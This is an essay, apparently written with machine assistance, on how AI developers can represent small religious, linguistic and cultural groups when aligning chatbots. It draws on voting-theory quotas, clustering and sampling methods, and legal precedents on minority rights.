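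Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted method is robust to clones, provided that each rater values similar answers similarly. They also tested it on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris", using an AI model to simulate raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training scored romance highest on the original data and art highest once clones were added, while the weighted scores barely changed. The test shows that clones can reverse a result, but the researchers leave open how often this happens in real training data.

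A developer should not extend this method from answers to the people who rate them. Members of a small church may rate answers almost identically because they share a faith, and an algorithm that gave less weight to similar raters would treat them as copies of one person.

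## Thresholds derived from representation and sample size

When members of a small church rate answers alike, they can claim representation on the basis of that agreement. Under a formula from voting theory, the developer decides how many different positions its system can represent, then divides the population by that number to get the threshold for such a claim.

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) defines justified representation for elections in which n voters fill k seats and can each approve any number of candidates. A group of at least n/k voters, the number per seat, has a claim to representation if all its members approve at least one candidate in common. The outcome violates the condition if nobody in such a group approves any of the winners. For an AI system, the candidates could be positions on a disputed question, and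 the seats could be places in an answer or a behaviour document.

### From places to a threshold

Suppose 1,000 people are choosing which positions a chatbot's answer about grief should include. If the answer has room for five positions, a cohesive group (one whose members all approve the same position) needs 200 people to be guaranteed representation, so a group of 150 has no guarantee. If the answer has room for ten, the threshold is 100, and the same group of 150 qualifies.

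Picking the most popular positions would not necessarily meet the condition. If 600 of the 1,000 people approve the same five secular positions, 250 approve one that mentions prayer, and 150 approve one that describes rites for ancestors, then the five most popular positions are all secular and 40% of people get nothing they approve. Justified representation rules this out because the 250 people who want prayer mentioned exceed the threshold of 200.

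Aziz and colleagues describe a procedure that always meets the condition. The developer picks the position with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats this with the people who remain. Suppose 200 people with a shared position were still waiting after five rounds. Their position was available in every round, so each winner must have had at least 200 supporters among the people remaining. Five rounds would then have set aside all 1,000 people, leaving nobody waiting. In the example, the procedure picks a secular position, then prayer, then the rites. The 150 get a place because there is room, though their group is too small to be guaranteed one.

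*Justified Representation* (Casey and Elkind, 2025) compares the Hare quota, n/k, with a lower threshold, the Droop quota. The Droop quota is n/(k + 1), rounded down, plus one.

| Places (k) | Hare quota for 1,000 people | Droop quota for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 501 |
| 2 | 500 | 334 |
| 5 | 200 | 167 |
| 10 | 100 | 91 |

The two quotas differ most when there are few places. With a single place, the Hare quota protects a position only if everyone approves it, while the Droop quota protects any position with a majority. The number of separate groups that meet the Droop quota can never exceed the number of places. With 1,000 people and five places, for example, the quota is 167, and six separate groups of that size would need 1,002 people.

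Suppose the 1,000 people form five groups of 170 and one of 150, with no overlap in what they approve. The Hare quota guarantees no group a place, whereas the Droop quota guarantees one to each of the five larger groups, which fills all the places. The Droop quota is therefore the better choice for a short answer, although it leaves the group of 150 without a place. National elections in Australia, Ireland and Malta use the Droop quota.

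Under either quota, the guarantee is weak. If 200 Catholics share a position, the Hare version is met as soon as one of them approves something in the answer, even if the other 199 approve nothing. A statement that everyone accepts, such as "grief takes time", would satisfy every group's claim. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) similarly notes that when seven opinions are chosen, two very popular ones may be enough to meet the condition, and the other five can then be anything. A stricter version requires each chosen opinion to represent about the same number of people. A developer should use something like it, because otherwise bland statements could fill the places that groups were competing for.

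### Which sides an AI answer should include

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose n/k as a way to decide which sides of a controversy a chatbot should present. An answer that included every position would be too long. Wikipedia's editors face the same problem when they decide which views are too "fringe" for an article, but a chatbot must decide for any question a user might ask. Under the proposal, the chatbot includes a position if enough people hold it, whether or not it seems plausible.

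The proposal appears in an appendix to a study that tested a definition of political neutrality. Stray and colleagues call an answer neutral if it gets the highest approval that both sides can give equally. To find it, they discard any answer if another gets higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

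They selected 20 contested US issues, such as abortion and gun control, and used one survey question per issue to sort people into "for" and "against". They took 200 prompts from real Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of different companies' models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 US participants each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue on seven questions, which produced 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

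| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to the definition of neutrality on 12 of the 20 issues. Grok's default was almost as even, but both sides liked it less. The other four defaults pleased liberals more on average, though this varied by issue.

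On average, people rated a balanced answer, which included their opponents' views, less than 10% below one that took their own side. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". Still, most people seem willing to tolerate balanced answers, which is encouraging for groups that want their views included.

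The study did not test the n/k rule. It assumed two sides for every issue, so it cannot show whether people would approve of an answer with five sides, or whether a group just below the threshold would accept being left out. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, also suggests using justified representation to choose a "jury" of models that each imitate one person's preferences and vote on an AI's answers. But Freedman picked the jurors at random and left justified representation to future work.

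The study's format has two places, so the Hare quota, n/k, is half the population. If 65% of people support a policy and 35% oppose it, the opponents are not guaranteed a place, though the study would have treated them as an equal side. They would qualify under the Droop quota, which is just over a third. A developer that wants to present both sides of ordinary political disputes should therefore use the Droop quota or allow more places.

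### Influence without a cutoff

Combining a threshold with equal approval makes the consideration a side receives jump at the threshold. With five places and the Hare quota, a side with 20% of the population would get the same consideration as a side with 80%, while a side with 19% might get none. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose population-proportional alignment, which avoids this jump because a group's influence grows with its size.

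Kim and colleagues start with a near tie, in which 50.1% of raters prefer one answer and 49.9% prefer another. Standard training without a restraining term produces a system that always gives the first answer. If a few raters change their minds, it produces one that always gives the second. Under exact proportionality, the system would give the first answer 50.1% of the time and the second 49.9%. Kim and colleagues measure how close a system comes to this by dividing the probability of each answer by the share of people who rank it first. The lowest of these ratios is 1 under exact proportionality and 0 if the system never gives some group's favourite answer.

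A developer cannot always achieve exact proportionality, because training data usually consists of comparisons between two answers, and different populations can produce the same comparisons. But the comparisons do limit each answer's possible share of first choices. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so its share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest share in any comparison with a rival. In the earlier example with 23 voters, the comparisons show that at most 8 rank A first, 11 rank B first and 10 rank C first. The true numbers are 8, 9 and 6. The method works out which group sizes fit the comparisons and chooses a policy close to them.

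Kim and colleagues also cap how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, based on its share of the raters. Fake accounts would get around this cap by inflating the group's share.

Proportional influence avoids disputes about whether a group has 19% or 20%, but it is a poor way to set a default answer. If 4% of users want prayer mentioned to the bereaved, a proportional chatbot would mention it in 4% of answers, chosen at random. About 96% of those mentions would go to people who did not want them, and the people who did would rarely get one. The method makes more sense for a system that recommends many items to each person, because everyone sees some of the variety.

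### Counting people or judging views

Overton pluralism instead includes a view if it is reasonable. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines an Overton-pluralistic model as one that gives all the reasonable answers to a question, as a set or combined into one response. The three approaches can treat the same group very differently.

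| Approach | 15% hold a reasonable view | 1% hold a reasonable view | 30% hold an unreasonable view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified representation, five places | No guarantee | No guarantee | Guaranteed |
| Exact population-proportional alignment | 15% of answers | 1% of answers | 30% of answers |
| Overton pluralism | Included | Included | Excluded |

Overton pluralism is the most generous to small groups, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* concedes that defining the Overton window may be difficult. If the developer defines it, a group that the developer considers unreasonable has no numerical threshold to appeal to. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reduce this discretion by requiring evidence that real people support or validate each view. Of the papers that met the criteria for their survey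 of research up to October 2026, four studied Overton pluralism across a whole population and none studied it for subgroups. Little is therefore known about whether members of small groups would recognise their own views in Overton-pluralistic answers.

Covering more views can also conflict with pleasing both sides. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. Stray and colleagues object that a coverage score rises with every added view, even one that makes the answer harder to read or loses another group's approval.

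The right test depends on what the user asked. If someone asks how different religions understand grief, a small tradition belongs in the answer because it is relevant, whatever its share of users. If someone says only that her father has died, the chatbot has room for one or two suggestions, and it is better to choose them by how many people would welcome each.

### Finding groups by clustering opinions

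A rule based on numbers also needs a way to decide who belongs to the same group. A developer could use existing labels such as "Catholic" or "conservative", but people who share a label often disagree. Stray and colleagues found that their participants' views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the usual liberal–conservative divide. The developer could instead group people whose opinions are similar.

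In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 US adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, using a platform called Polis (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants had to be somewhat familiar with generative AI. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries. Software then placed each person on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and clustered people who were close together. This produced two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.

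To choose principles, the researchers calculated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the shares together. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 85% in the other scored 0.765. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which produced a cutoff of 0.723. They matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution at the time to compare models trained on the two documents. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions than the model trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

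Multiplying the groups' agreement rates strongly protects each recognised group. Even if everyone in one group agreed with a statement, it would fail unless at least 72.3% of the other group agreed too. A minority that does not form its own cluster has almost no protection. Suppose a church has 50 members in a cluster of 700, and they all reject a statement that the other 650 accept. Agreement in the cluster is still 93%, and if 90% of the second cluster agrees, the statement passes with a score of 0.84. If a different software setting had made the church a third cluster, its 0% agreement would have reduced the score to zero, giving the church a veto.

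More clusters also make it harder for a statement to pass. With 90% agreement in every cluster, a statement scores 0.729 with three clusters and passes, but 0.656 with four and fails. The rule selects for common ground and drops requests that only one group supports, whereas justified representation reserves places for those requests. With 1,002 participants and 95 places, a threshold of n/k would have given any 11 participants who agreed on an idea a claim to a place, but an idea that only those 11 supported could not pass under the rule the researchers used.

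In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) questions whether this kind of clustering is fair. Polis needs a complete table of votes, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. The gaps were large in the 2023 experiment, where 38,252 votes covered at most 14% of the possible combinations of person and statement. Filling the gaps with averages makes people look more alike than they may be, and Grossi objects that it attributes opinions to participants who never expressed them. The clustering method also minimises the total distance between people and the centres of their clusters, which can leave some individuals far from the centre that is supposed to represent them.

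*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) develops the alternative that Stray and colleagues recommend. It extends the n/k idea to points on a map, so that the closer together a group's members are, the closer its representatives must be. Suppose 10,000 people are at one point, 1,000 are at another, and there are 11 representatives to choose. Each representative corresponds to 1,000 people, so the large group should get ten and the small group one. Some earlier definitions of fair clustering would have allowed the reverse, because they depended only on each person's distance from the nearest representative. The new method does not need a list of protected groups, and Aziz, Lee and colleagues prove that a solution always exists.

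An excluded group should be able to check the result. Aziz, Brill and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly verify whether a result satisfies basic justified representation, but that a stronger version, which gives large groups several places, is hard to verify. *Check, Please* (2026) looks for a similar fairness test for clustering that would be fast enough for large datasets. If a developer published anonymised votes, an excluded group such as a church could run such a test itself.

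Language models can also write positions that nobody proposed. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), a model predicts how much each participant would agree with a new statement and drafts statements that a large group would support. A voting rule then selects a set that satisfies justified representation. This could help two denominations find wording that both accept. But the guarantee of representation depends on the model's predictions, which may be least reliable for the beliefs least covered in its training data.

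### How small a group a sample can detect

A group can also be poorly represented because the developer's sample contains too few of its members. Austria recognises a religious society only if its members make up at least 0.2% of the population. A group of that minimum size would have two members on average in a random sample of 1,000, about the size of OpenAI's panel. The chance that the sample contains none is 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%. In another 27% of samples, a single person would have to speak for the whole group.

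| Share of population | Average number in a sample of 1,000 | Chance of none | Sample needed for 100 members on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | Almost zero | 2,000 |
| 1% | 10 | Less than 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 13.5% | 50,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 61% | 200,000 |

Detecting a group takes far fewer people than learning what it wants. If half of 100 randomly chosen members favour a change, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With ten members it is about 31 points, so the result is almost no evidence of whether most of the group agrees.

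Any threshold applied to a survey sample can exclude a group that deserves a place by chance. A group that makes up 21% of the population should qualify for one of five places, but about one in five samples of 1,000 people would include fewer than the 200 members it needs. A developer should therefore repeat the survey when a group narrowly misses the threshold.

Errors about different groups can also cancel out in an overall average. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group, but its overall prediction of 50% is correct. Dividing people into finer groups would expose the error but leave fewer respondents in each. A survey may have enough women and enough Buddhists to study each group, but only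 three Buddhist women under 30.

### Collecting more data from small groups

The usual remedy is oversampling, which means recruiting more members of a group than its share of the population would produce. A developer could add 100 members of a group with a 0.2% share to its sample of 1,000. When it estimates what the whole population wants, it counts each of them about one-fiftieth as much as anyone else, so the group's influence on that estimate stays at 0.2%. When it estimates what the group wants, it uses all 100 answers without reducing their weight. Oversampling gives the developer a better estimate of the group's views, but the developer must still decide how much weight the group should have.

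A sample that starts out representative may not stay that way. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) reports on a study in Singapore in which the initial pool matched the population but later participants did not. It recommends oversampling underrepresented people and notes that technology is a barrier for some, such as the elderly.

To oversample a 0.2% group by random screening, a developer would have to contact about 50,000 people and ask each about their beliefs to find 100 members. Recruiting through the group's own organisation would cost less, but it would miss members who have little to do with the organisation. The developer also cannot oversample a group that nobody has noticed. A reasonable approach is to let any organisation request an oversample by presenting some evidence that its members' answers differ from everyone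 else's.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, partly automate the choice of whose feedback to collect. A developer can save money by having an AI model predict which answer each person would prefer, but the predictions are worse for some people than for others. Their method estimates where the predictions are wrong and allocates a limited amount of human feedback accordingly. It gives extra priority to people the current data represents poorly and to any group the developer chooses.

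The method scores how accurately the data represents each person, from 0 to 1. In one setting the researchers tested, a correction for someone who scores 0.6 counts about four times as much as an equally large correction for someone who scores 0.9. When only 20% of comparisons had real labels and the rest had AI predictions, models trained on the data recovered 75% to 86% of the average accuracy lost by using AI predictions alone.

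These results come from invented characters with synthetic preferences, so they do not show how well the method would work for real minorities. The method also relies on other AI models to estimate where its predictions are wrong. If all the models share a stereotype of a small faith, their agreement will make the estimated error low, and the method will be unlikely to ask the believers. A developer should therefore reserve some of its budget for questions to randomly chosen people, including those whose preferences it thinks it already knows.

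### Choices the formula leaves open

Someone still has to choose k, so critics can object that n/k only replaces one arbitrary number with another. Grossi suggests that k could be the number of ideas that fit comfortably on a screen. That is easier to defend than a bare percentage, since outsiders can count the positions in an answer and test how many readers can follow. But a developer could exclude a group by shortening the AI's answers so that they hold fewer positions. Cutting k from five to two doubles the Droop quota, from 167 people in 1,000 to 334. To prevent this, the developer should fix k before it knows which groups would qualify.

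The number of places also varies with what the developer is allocating.

| What has places | k | Share needed under the Droop quota |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer | 2 | Just over 33% |
| Written answer | 5 | About 17% |
| Yearly consultation | 20 | About 5% |
| Behaviour document | 95 | About 1% |

The church in the earlier examples has 0.5% of a chatbot's users worldwide, so it would be guaranteed a place only in a document with at least 200 places. In its home country, it has 3% of users, so the document would need about 33. The church could therefore claim a place in a document of 95 principles written for that country, but not in a five-part answer. The formula is useful only where places are scarce. Correcting a factual error about the church doesn't take a place from anyone else, so n/k gives no reason to require a minimum number of supporters for the correction.

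Whether a group is cohesive depends on how the developer measures the distance between opinions. Suppose 120 of 1,000 people want a chatbot to mention prayer to the bereaved, and another 120 want it to mention meditation. With five places, neither group qualifies alone. If the developer treats the two requests as similar, the combined group of 240 qualifies, but the developer might represent it with a phrase like "spiritual practice" that neither group asked for. A developer can guard against this by showing members the exact wording meant to represent them and counting only those who approve it. This would also make it harder to use a clustering program to hide a decision about who counts as similar.

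A more serious objection is that popular views may be false or harmful. Stray and colleagues reply that a view with enough supporters to cause a recognisable controversy is no longer fringe, and that factions shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence. They also expect people to give misleading arguments from the other side lower ratings, which would make answers more accurate, but they have not tested this.

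Their reply is persuasive for disputes about values, the only ones they studied. It is weaker for facts, because the number of people who believe something is not evidence that it is true. A chatbot can say that many people hold a belief and then explain what the evidence shows, which acknowledges the group without endorsing its claim. Harmful views are harder to deal with when their target is a small group. If 25% of users want a chatbot to warn people against a sect, a five-place rule guarantees that their view is represented. The sect's members might make up only 0.2% of users, and the rule doesn't guarantee that the same answer will include their reply.

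## Protection for groups too small to reach a threshold

The n/k formula doesn't guarantee a sect with 0.2% of users a place in a short answer, but lawmakers have protected small groups in two ways. Some laws let a group qualify by either its share of the population or its absolute size. Others give a right to each person, so the size of the group doesn't matter.

### A share or a number

Section 203 of the US Voting Rights Act requires some local governments to provide ballots and other election help in languages besides English. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Section 203 Language Determinations*, a county meets the size requirement if more than 5% of its voting-age citizens, or more than 10,000 of them, speak the same minority language and have limited English. An education test also applies, based on how many of those speakers left school before completing fifth grade.

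The original law had only the 5% test. Congress added the 10,000 test in 1992, according to the think tank Demos, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the new law could have a large effect on voting in Los Angeles, Orange and San Diego counties. In a county with 6 million voting-age citizens, 30,000 Korean speakers with limited English would be only 0.5% of the total, so they would qualify only under the 10,000 test. In a county with 20,000 voting-age citizens, 1,200 such speakers would be 6% of the total and would qualify only under the 5% test.

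There are good reasons for both tests. Translating a ballot costs about the same whether 10,000 or 300,000 people use it, so the absolute number shows whether the translation is worth paying for. The percentage test matters in a small county, where excluding a group with 6% of the votes could change who wins an election.

A third test, in the statute as published by govinfo, uses a smaller denominator. Suppose a county of 50,000 voting-age citizens contains a reservation with 2,000 American Indian voting-age citizens, 150 of whom speak Navajo and have limited English. Those 150 people are 0.3% of the county's voting-age citizens but 7.5% of the reservation's American Indian voting-age citizens, so they pass a 5% test measured within the reservation.

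The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases 2021 Determinations for Section 203* (2021) lists 331 counties and smaller jurisdictions, and three whole states. Los Angeles County must provide help in six languages, more than anywhere else, according to the Native American Rights Fund. The Bureau revises the list every five years, so a new one is due around the end of 2026. But Section 203 covers only Spanish and Asian, American Indian and Alaska Native languages, so no revision of the list could extend help to a group of 50,000 Haitian Creole speakers.

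Finland uses a similar rule to decide where local authorities must serve people in both Finnish and Swedish. Under Finland's *Language Act* (2003), a municipality becomes bilingual when speakers of the minority language make up 8% of its population or number 3,000. It loses that status only when they fall below both 3,000 people and 6%, and even then the local council can ask to keep it for ten years. In a decree for 2023 to 2032, the Finnish government, or Statsrådet (2022), named 33 bilingual municipalities on the mainland. Saarela (2026), in *Finlandssvenskarna 2026*, gives population figures for 2024 that show how each part of the rule works:

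| Municipality | Swedish speakers | Share | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantaa | 5,348 | 2.1% | Bilingual | More than 3,000 people |
| Lohja | 1,568 | 3.4% | Bilingual | The council asked for it |
| Pyhtää | 331 | 6.6% | Bilingual | Already bilingual and still above 6% |
| Kaarina | 1,846 | 5.1% | Finnish only | Below 3,000 people and 8% |

Without the 3,000 test, Helsinki, Turku and Vantaa would become Finnish-only unless their councils objected, because Swedish speakers are less than 6% of the population in each. Almost a fifth of the country's Swedish speakers live in those three cities. The gap between the 8% needed to gain bilingual status and the 6% needed to keep it protects places like Pyhtää, which would need about 400 Swedish speakers to qualify today but can remain bilingual with 331. This is fairer than Austria's exemption for its older churches, since every municipality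 gets the same margin.

The count also depends on how speakers are registered. Finland's population register allows each person only one mother tongue, so parents in a bilingual family must choose one for their child. In Lohja, among children born from 2018 to 2022 with one Swedish-registered and one Finnish-registered parent, 33 are registered as Swedish speakers and 30 as Finnish speakers.

A developer could use the same kind of rule. The church in the earlier examples has 3 million members among a chatbot's 600 million users, so it would fail a threshold of 1% but pass a threshold of 1% or one million people. The drawback is that far more groups could qualify, since up to 600 separate groups can each have a million users, but only 100 can each have 1%. The rule therefore works better for benefits that a developer can give to many groups at once, such as support for their languages, than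 for places in a short answer.

Some of Finland's language rights have no threshold and protect each person when the stakes are high. A Swedish speaker in Kaarina cannot expect Swedish street signs, because the size of the local minority determines everyday services. But she can use Swedish if the municipality opens a case that directly affects her fundamental rights, and authorities must publish important safety information in both languages throughout the country.

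### Individual conscience

In *Thomas v. Review Board of the Indiana Employment Security Division* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court protected a Jehovah's Witness's religious objection to making weapons, even though a fellow Witness did not share it. Thomas made sheet steel at a foundry until his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. Every other department also made weapons, so he quit, and Indiana refused him unemployment benefits. A friend at the company, also a Witness, had told him that the work was not "unscriptural".

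Indiana's highest court relied partly on that disagreement when it ruled against Thomas. It also thought his position was inconsistent, because he was willing to make steel that might end up in a tank. The US Supreme Court reversed, holding that religious freedom also protects a belief that others in the same sect reject, and that judges should ask only whether Thomas had an honest conviction that his religion forbade the work. The state could still have denied him benefits if it had a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Court made it harder for believers to claim exceptions from general laws, but it did not overrule the unemployment cases.

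In *Eweida and Others v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which the law did require a group. Nadia Eweida, a Coptic Christian who worked at a British Airways check-in desk, wanted to wear a small cross where passengers could see it. The uniform code did not allow this, and she spent several months at home without pay before the airline changed the code. She lost in the British courts, partly because the law on indirect discrimination protected people only if a rule disadvantaged them as a group, and as far as the courts knew, nobody else among about 30,000 uniformed staff had made the same demand.

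The European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had failed to protect Nadia Eweida's freedom of religion after British Airways refused to let her wear a visible cross at work. She did not have to prove that Christianity required her to wear it. The airline already let other staff wear turbans and headscarves without any sign of harm to its image, so protecting that image was a weak reason to refuse her.

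Other applicants in the same case lost. A hospital had told Shirley Chaplin, a nurse, to remove her cross and chain because a patient might pull it or it might touch an open wound. Lillian Ladele, a registrar, had refused to register same-sex civil partnerships. The court accepted that their employers could put patients' safety and other people's rights first. One person's conscience can therefore require a serious answer, but it does not entitle her to impose the burden on others.

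A chatbot user whose views are stricter than her church's is in a similar position to Thomas. If she asks the chatbot to follow her reading of the rules on food or prayer, the developer has no reason to check whether her bishop agrees. The developer also needs little proof of her sincerity, because she would gain little by lying about her beliefs in her own settings.

### Disability accommodation

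Disability law also protects people based on individual need. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, an employer must make reasonable changes for a qualified worker with a disability unless the changes would cause undue hardship. An employee who needs software that reads a screen aloud does not have to find colleagues who need it too. The U.S. Code's *Supplemental Provisions* (2023) contains both approaches within the Voting Rights Act. Section 203 has its size tests, while another section lets any individual voter who is blind, disabled or illiterate bring a helper into the polling station.

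Waiting for someone to ask does not always work, because a blind customer who cannot use a website may leave without telling the company why. Britain's Equality Act 2010 therefore requires businesses that serve the public to anticipate the needs of disabled people and make reasonable adjustments in advance. A similar duty would make sense for AI systems. If a voice assistant treats every pause as the end of a sentence, a person with a stammer cannot use it, and the company should find that out in testing.

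Such claims are limited by the work needed to meet them, not by the number of people who support them. Changing the length of a pause takes little work. Teaching a model to understand one person's severely impaired speech might take months, and the developer could reasonably offer typed input instead. The developer can consider how many people support each of two large improvements when deciding which to make first, but a person who cannot use the product at all should get a reply without having to collect signatures.

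### A minimum that excluded local groups

Some harms give no single person an obvious claim. If a building project lowers the groundwater in a park, for example, the most likely objector may be a local association. Sweden used to let an environmental association appeal against a permit only if its purpose was environmental protection, it had been active in the country for three years, and it had at least 2,000 members.

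In *Djurgården-Lilla Värtans Miljöskyddsförening v Stockholms kommun genom dess marknämnd* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the membership rule. Stockholm planned a tunnel for electric cables that would require pumping out groundwater. A Swedish court refused to hear a local association's appeal because the association had too few members. EU law, however, required wide access to the courts for environmental groups.

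The Swedish government admitted that only two associations in the country had at least 2,000 members. It suggested that local groups could ask one of the two to appeal for them. The CJEU replied that a national association might not care about a small local project. The association would also probably get more requests than it could take on, and would have to choose among them by its own criteria, which no court could review. Sweden also argued that local groups could take part before officials granted a permit, but the CJEU held that an earlier chance to comment did not justify denying them an appeal.

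The CJEU accepted that some minimum membership requirement might help show that an association exists and is active. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, who advised the court in the case, would have ruled out any minimum, according to the UN-backed legal portal InforMEA. Sweden lowered its requirement to 100 members, according to a Swedish reply to a questionnaire from EUFJE, a forum of environmental judges. An association with fewer members can now qualify by showing public support in another way, according to the European e-Justice Portal.

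A minimum of 100 members is enough to show that an association isn't just one person using an organization's name. Raising it to 2,000 added little proof of that and excluded nearly every association. The ruling applies to one EU law, and an appeal only lets judges check whether a permit is lawful. But the reasoning is useful for AI developers that hear from large religious or civic coalitions. A coalition of universities may have no interest in a mistake about a sect with 5,000 members, so the sect should be able to report the mistake itself.

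### Recognition based on history

Finland's language rules can give a group's history in the country more weight than its size. About 612,000 residents have a mother tongue other than Finnish or Swedish, more than twice the number of Swedish speakers. They are divided among many languages, over 120 in Vantaa alone, according to the City of Vantaa's *Vantaa in brief*. Even if 20,000 people in Vantaa spoke Russian, the city would not become bilingual in Russian, because the rule for bilingual municipalities covers only Finnish and Swedish. According to the encyclopedia article *Languages of Finland*, the Sami languages, spoken by an Indigenous people, are official in four northern municipalities, including part of Sodankylä, whatever share of residents speak them.

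Indigenous peoples usually base their claims on having governed themselves before the present state existed. Having few living descendants does not void a treaty or make an unlawful taking of land lawful. The Augustine Band of Cahuilla Indians in California, a federally recognised tribe, has had fewer than 20 members.

The US Department of the Interior's rules for acknowledging additional tribes, revised in 2015, have seven criteria and no minimum membership. Outsiders must have identified the group as an American Indian entity since 1900. Over the same period, the group must have formed a distinct community and had political influence over its members. It needs a governing document or a written account of how it governs itself, and its members must descend from a historical tribe. The group must not consist mainly of members of another recognised tribe, and Congress must not have ended or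 forbidden its relationship with the federal government.

Groups can meet some of these criteria with evidence based on percentages, but these are percentages of the group's own members, so a group of 300 can pass as easily as one of 30,000. For example, a group can show that it is a community by proving that more than half its members live in an area occupied almost exclusively by the group.

Continuity is the hardest part to prove because governments took land, moved families and sent children to distant schools, leaving the communities they disrupted most with the weakest evidence. Different bodies can also reach opposite conclusions about the same people. In 1978, a jury in a land case found that the Mashpee of Massachusetts were not a tribe when they filed their lawsuit, but the Interior Department recognised them as one in 2007.

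A group's history matters most to a developer when the group has a special connection to what a model produces. Suppose a people of 800 reserves a ceremonial song for initiated members, but a chatbot recites it because an anthropologist's recording was in the training data. To decide how to respond, the developer needs to know whose song it is and who may speak for them. The number of users who object is a poor guide. The group's history would not entitle the 800 people to decide how the chatbot comforts grieving people outside the group.

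### The argument over minority rights

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka made the best-known liberal case for group rights in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argues that people need a culture to be free, because its language and institutions give them a range of meaningful lives to choose from. A state inevitably supports the majority's culture when it chooses an official language, a school curriculum and public holidays. Members of a minority can then lose access to their own culture through no choice of their own, because the majority outvotes and outspends them. Special rights, such as the right to schools in their language, correct that disadvantage.

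Kymlicka argues that national minorities have stronger rights than immigrants because they had their own institutions before they became part of the state, while immigrants mostly chose to leave theirs. This would support Finland's different treatment of Swedish and Russian. The distinction is much less convincing for refugees and immigrants' children, who did not choose to move.

His argument applies partly to AI systems. A chatbot has to answer in some language and with some assumptions about grief, so the developer cannot avoid favouring somebody's culture. But a believer who dislikes the default can change her settings, and her church can still hold funerals as before. A speaker of a small language has a better case. If a model has barely learned her language, no setting will help, and as more of daily life depends on such models, she may have to use another language to take part in it.

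In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas criticised an earlier version of Kymlicka's argument. He points out that groups form, split and merge, partly in response to the benefits on offer, so a law that gives rights to a group also helps to create it. Groups are also divided internally, and their leaders and ordinary members often want different things. Kukathas would give people the freedom to associate with whomever they like and to leave, but would give groups no further rights.

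Austria's rules support Kukathas's first point, since the Alevi federation had to keep amending its statutes to look distinct from its rival. But freedom of association doesn't help speakers of a small language, who are already free to associate with each other and still have no usable chatbot. His objection is much stronger against giving a group control over its members than against giving those members a service they lack.

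### When leaders speak against members

Kymlicka shares part of this worry. He separates external protections, which shield a group from the wider society's decisions, from internal restrictions, which a group uses to stop its members from questioning or changing its customs. He argues that liberals can support many external protections but should generally reject internal restrictions.

One right can serve both purposes. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), Julia Martinez challenged her tribe's rule denying membership to the children of women who married outsiders, but not to those of men who did. The US Supreme Court held that she could not bring her claim against the tribe in federal court. The decision protected the tribe's self-government from outsiders and left Martinez with only tribal institutions to turn to.

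Kukathas answers that a member who objects can leave. But she may lose her family, home and livelihood if she does. One Hutterite colony, which held all property in common, expelled men after they joined another church. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the men could not claim a share of the property, despite their years of work in the colony.

A chatbot can make it easier or harder for someone to leave a community. Suppose the elders of a strict community ask a developer to have the chatbot discourage members from reading criticism of the faith. If the developer applied that rule to everyone who mentioned belonging to the community, it would also apply to a young woman who asked in private how to leave, and she may have no one else to ask. Nearly unanimous support among the other members would not justify this, because she is the one who would lose access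 to help.

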